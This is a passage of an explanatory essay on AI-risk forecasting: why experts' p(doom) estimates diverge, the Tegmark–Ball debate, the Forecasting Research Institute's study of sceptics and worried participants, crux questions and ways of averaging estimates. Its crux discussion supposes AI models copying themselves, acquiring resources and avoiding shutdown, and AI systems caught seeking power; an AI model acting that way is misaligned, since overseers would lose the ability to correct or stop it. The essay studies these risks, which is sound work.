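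Researchers in other fields seldom settle their differences either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint studies with their intellectual opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted at least somewhat, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". These scholars had theories and reputations to defend, so the survey doesn't show how often people disagree when they have nothing to signal. It does show that a stalemate over AI is not unusual. Disagreement alone is therefore very weak evidence of signalling, and a listener who wants to know more has to look at what the disagreement consists of.

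### Where a gap can come from

Two stated probabilities can differ for at least five reasons, each of which would leave a different trace.

| Source of the gap | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Event meant | The gap narrows when both people answer the same written question |
| Causal model | They disagree about a particular step, and the gap narrows when both assume the same answer to it |
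| Prior | They agree on how strong each piece of evidence is, but the ratio between their odds stays the same |
| Weight given to others | Their independent impressions are much closer together, or further apart, than the numbers they state |
| Reporting | A number changes with the audience or the reward, while the speaker's answers about each step don't |

Tegmark and Ball probably differ in most of these ways. In Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Liron Shapira asked Ball how likely a runaway superintelligence was without any added regulation. Ball asked whether doom meant extinction. Shapira said that half of humanity dying might count, and Tegmark asked about a permanent "1984". Ball settled on AI systems taking over the world and killing large numbers of people, and said "0.01% or something like that". About eight minutes later, Tegmark put the chance of losing control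 at over 90% if AI continued without anything like the FDA, the American drug regulator. Shapira summed this up as "0.1% versus 90%", making Ball's number ten times too high.

Asking Tegmark and Ball the same question would narrow the gap between their estimates, but probably not by much. Suppose Tegmark thinks that AI has a 30% chance of staying unregulated, that regulation would remove the danger, and that large numbers of people would have a 50% chance of dying if humanity lost control. (These figures are invented, though he did say he was "quite optimistic" that governments would step in.) His answer to Ball's question would then be 13.5%, still 1,350 times Ball's estimate. In log-odds, the gap would shrink by only about a third.

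Much of the remaining disagreement between Ball and Tegmark seems to come from their causal models. Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that looked capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known it caused birth defects. They also start from different precedents. Tegmark thinks of superintelligence as a new species, more capable than humans in every way, while Ball thinks of iron and computers, which people have long used to make better iron and better computers without the process running out of control.

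Tegmark and Ball also gave different weight to other people's opinions. Tegmark cited the warnings of Alan Turing, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, while Ball thought that people who sit around discussing possible risks tend to overstate them. The debate offers no way to check whether either man stated his actual views, because both spoke in public and under their own names.

Some of the gap may not reflect any disagreement about the facts. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, because only one side is known to have one, and 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. CSET suggests reporting both kinds of number, as Belief and Plausibility. Ball said that nobody had given persuasive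 evidence of how AI would cause extinction, which sounds like counting only the known stars, while Tegmark's statement that there was no guarantee of a good outcome sounds like counting every side that might have one.

Shapira thinks Tegmark's and Ball's policies follow from their numbers, so he expects that they would propose similar ones if they both believed something like 25% or 40%. Ball's arguments in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* suggest otherwise. He said that established interests would use a licensing body to block useful technology, and that such a body might make AI less safe and would make tyranny more likely. These objections don't depend on a takeover being improbable. A person who puts the risk at 40% and thinks licensing would raise it to 45% should oppose licensing. Shapira could have tested his claim by asking Ball what he would support if he believed 40%, and Tegmark what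 he would support if he believed 0.01%.

Ball did fear another outcome. He called it "very likely" that AI would leave a small group in control of the state, with a large underclass beneath it. If that were permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, and his p(doom) would then be far above 0.01%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute investigated the causes of such gaps by giving participants the same question and plenty of time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on particular risks. The 11 worried participants were recruited mostly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy,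 which funded the project.

Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or an economy about a hundredth of today's size. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, where the two tried to summarise each other's views.

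| Group | | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | before | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics | after | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Worried | before | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Worried | after | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who had mistyped the first number.

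### How to measure a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, a participant gave the probability that the event (C) would happen by 2030, and the probability of existential catastrophe (U) if it did. The organisers then calculated the participant's probability of catastrophe if C didn't happen, using the rule that the two possibilities must average out to the current estimate:

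P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks that event C is 35% likely and would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if C doesn't happen must then be 15.7%. The value to her of asking whether C will happen is how much she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty about the catastrophe. Here that is about 2% of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which was enough to place a question near the top of the worried group's list.

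A perfect crux between two people is an event to which they assign different probabilities but which they would interpret in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine one person who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 40%. Both think a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the growth, which the first considers 1% likely and the second 44%. By 2030 they will know whether it happened, and they will then agree almost completely about the risk of catastrophe.

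The best question the project found fell far short of this. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The median worried participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the worried group's would be 25%. So the two groups disagreed about both how likely the event was and what it would mean. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by around 5%.

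Arithmetic explains part of this. A person whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Sceptics with very low estimates must therefore expect their estimates to stay low, however open-minded they are.

Several things people often argue about didn't matter to either group. The median participant in each wouldn't change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, if the government required testing of AI systems before release, or if AI systems wrote successful apps and academic articles. The questions that did matter differed between the groups, so settling one group's questions would do little to persuade the other. The worried participants cared about progress in alignment and about war between major powers, and such a war would raise their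 median estimate to 40%. The sceptics cared about new technologies that could kill everyone, and about AI systems caught seeking power or swinging an election.

### Different worldviews or different loyalties?

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains much of the disagreement. When they asked everyone for both sides' best arguments, the two groups gave largely the same lists. One sceptic, when asked for the other side's case, complained about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found a gap. The worried group's first argument was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when they listed that group's arguments. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong, so each side treated the outcome it expected as the default and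 put the burden of proof on the other.

That fits the explanation the researchers call a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, but the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing something dangerous.

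Another reader thought it too early to call this a worldview. The worried group might trust long arguments about every subject, which would be a general habit of mind, or only about AI, which may be special pleading for a favourite idea. The institute wants to study whether the difference shows up in other debates. A third reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, whatever their temperament, because the historical record is evidence against them.

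Questions about the longer term give the best evidence for a real difference in outlook. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). Asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. The groups disagreed about timing, with the median worried participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

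The sceptics' answers are reasonably consistent with each other. If a 30% risk of severe harm were spread evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points of it would fall before 2100, and their median estimate for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by then was 1%. Someone who gives a low number to show that they belong with the sensible people probably wouldn't give 30% for severe harm. This is only moderate evidence against the identity reading, because people aren't normally asked for thousand-year estimates. No group has a customary answer, so people may feel free to say what they think.

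The finding that most favours the identity reading is that, for each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried participants' median would fall to 6% if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, and the sceptics' would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster reached 5%. Neither group gave nearly as much weight to the other side's authorities. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect their peers to move only in response to surprising new evidence, but they accept that some may just follow their friends.

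However, the two questions aren't symmetrical. One asks whether alignment researchers will become less worried. A sceptic at 0.1% would take that as confirmation and has almost no room to lower their own estimate, so the answer can't show how much sceptics trust alignment researchers. The other asks whether superforecasters will become more worried, which would be new information for anyone. A fairer test would ask sceptics how they would respond if the researchers' estimates doubled, and worried participants how they would respond if the superforecasters' estimates halved.

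The set-up may have encouraged loyalty too. The organisers chose people for having low or high estimates and put them into groups labelled by those views, and one sceptic wrote about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team". But most people in both groups said they were satisfied with their opponents, which doesn't fit well with Cowen and Hanson's idea that people in a disagreement don't see each other as honest. On this evidence, different expectations about the speed of change probably explain more of the gap than loyalty does, though loyalty could still be the reason some participants acquired those expectations.

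The sceptics' remarks also undermine the idea that policy simply follows from the probability estimate. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

### One number for a divided group

News reports and summaries usually reduce a group of expert estimates to a single figure, which can depend heavily on the kind of average used. Suppose five experts answer 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The mean is 23% and the median is 5%. The geometric mean of odds is found by converting each answer into odds, multiplying the five together and taking the fifth root. Converted back to a probability, it is 4%.

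| Method | Original answers | Lowest answer becomes one in a million | Highest answer becomes 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23% | 23% | 25% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4% | 1.6% | 14% |

The mean is the right choice for someone who thinks that one of the five experts has the correct model but has no idea which. It is also convenient for decisions, because the expected number of deaths is proportional to the probability. However, low answers barely affect it. The expert who says 90% contributes 18 of the mean's 23 percentage points, while changing the lowest answer from one in ten thousand to one in a million would make no visible difference.

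The geometric mean of odds makes sense if all five are looking at the same thing and each has made an independent error, too high or too low by some factor. It treats 99% and 1% symmetrically. Another advantage is that if everyone sees the same new evidence and agrees on its strength, the result is the same whether they update before or after their answers are combined. But it gives extreme answers a lot of influence, which is unwise if some people exaggerate to make a point. A single answer of zero, like Marc Andreessen's, would make the combined estimate zero.

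The median is the safest summary when some answers may be jokes, signals of group loyalty or typing errors, because no single respondent can move it far by exaggerating. It describes the typical respondent but, for the same reason, doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are, so a decision-maker who cares about a small chance of disaster learns little from it.

Averaging estimates can give the wrong answer when people hold separate pieces of evidence. Ruth and Sam said 31% and 18%, and every method in the table would combine those into about 24%. The correct answer was 47%, above both estimates, because two independent warnings together justify a higher probability than either one alone.

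Averages are most misleading when a group consists of two camps. At the end of the 2023 project, the mean of all 22 estimates was 12%, a hundred times the typical sceptic's answer and little more than half the typical worried participant's. The median was 2.2%, halfway between the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) and the lowest in the worried group (2.4%). The median depended entirely on those two estimates and on the organisers' decision to recruit equal numbers from each camp. With a few more sceptics, it would have fallen into the sceptics' range.

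Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell slightly, so even the direction of change can depend on the choice of average. Experts in the same camp can also disagree with each other. The sceptics' highest and lowest final estimates differed by a factor of 20,000, whereas the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170.

It would be more informative to report that 11 people typically said about 0.1% and 11 typically said about 20%, and to give the range within each camp. A minister who has to act today and trusts both camps equally can still work out the 12%. But one who hears only "12%" will probably assume that most of the experts are moderately worried, and won't think to ask whether AI will transform the world in twenty years or four hundred.
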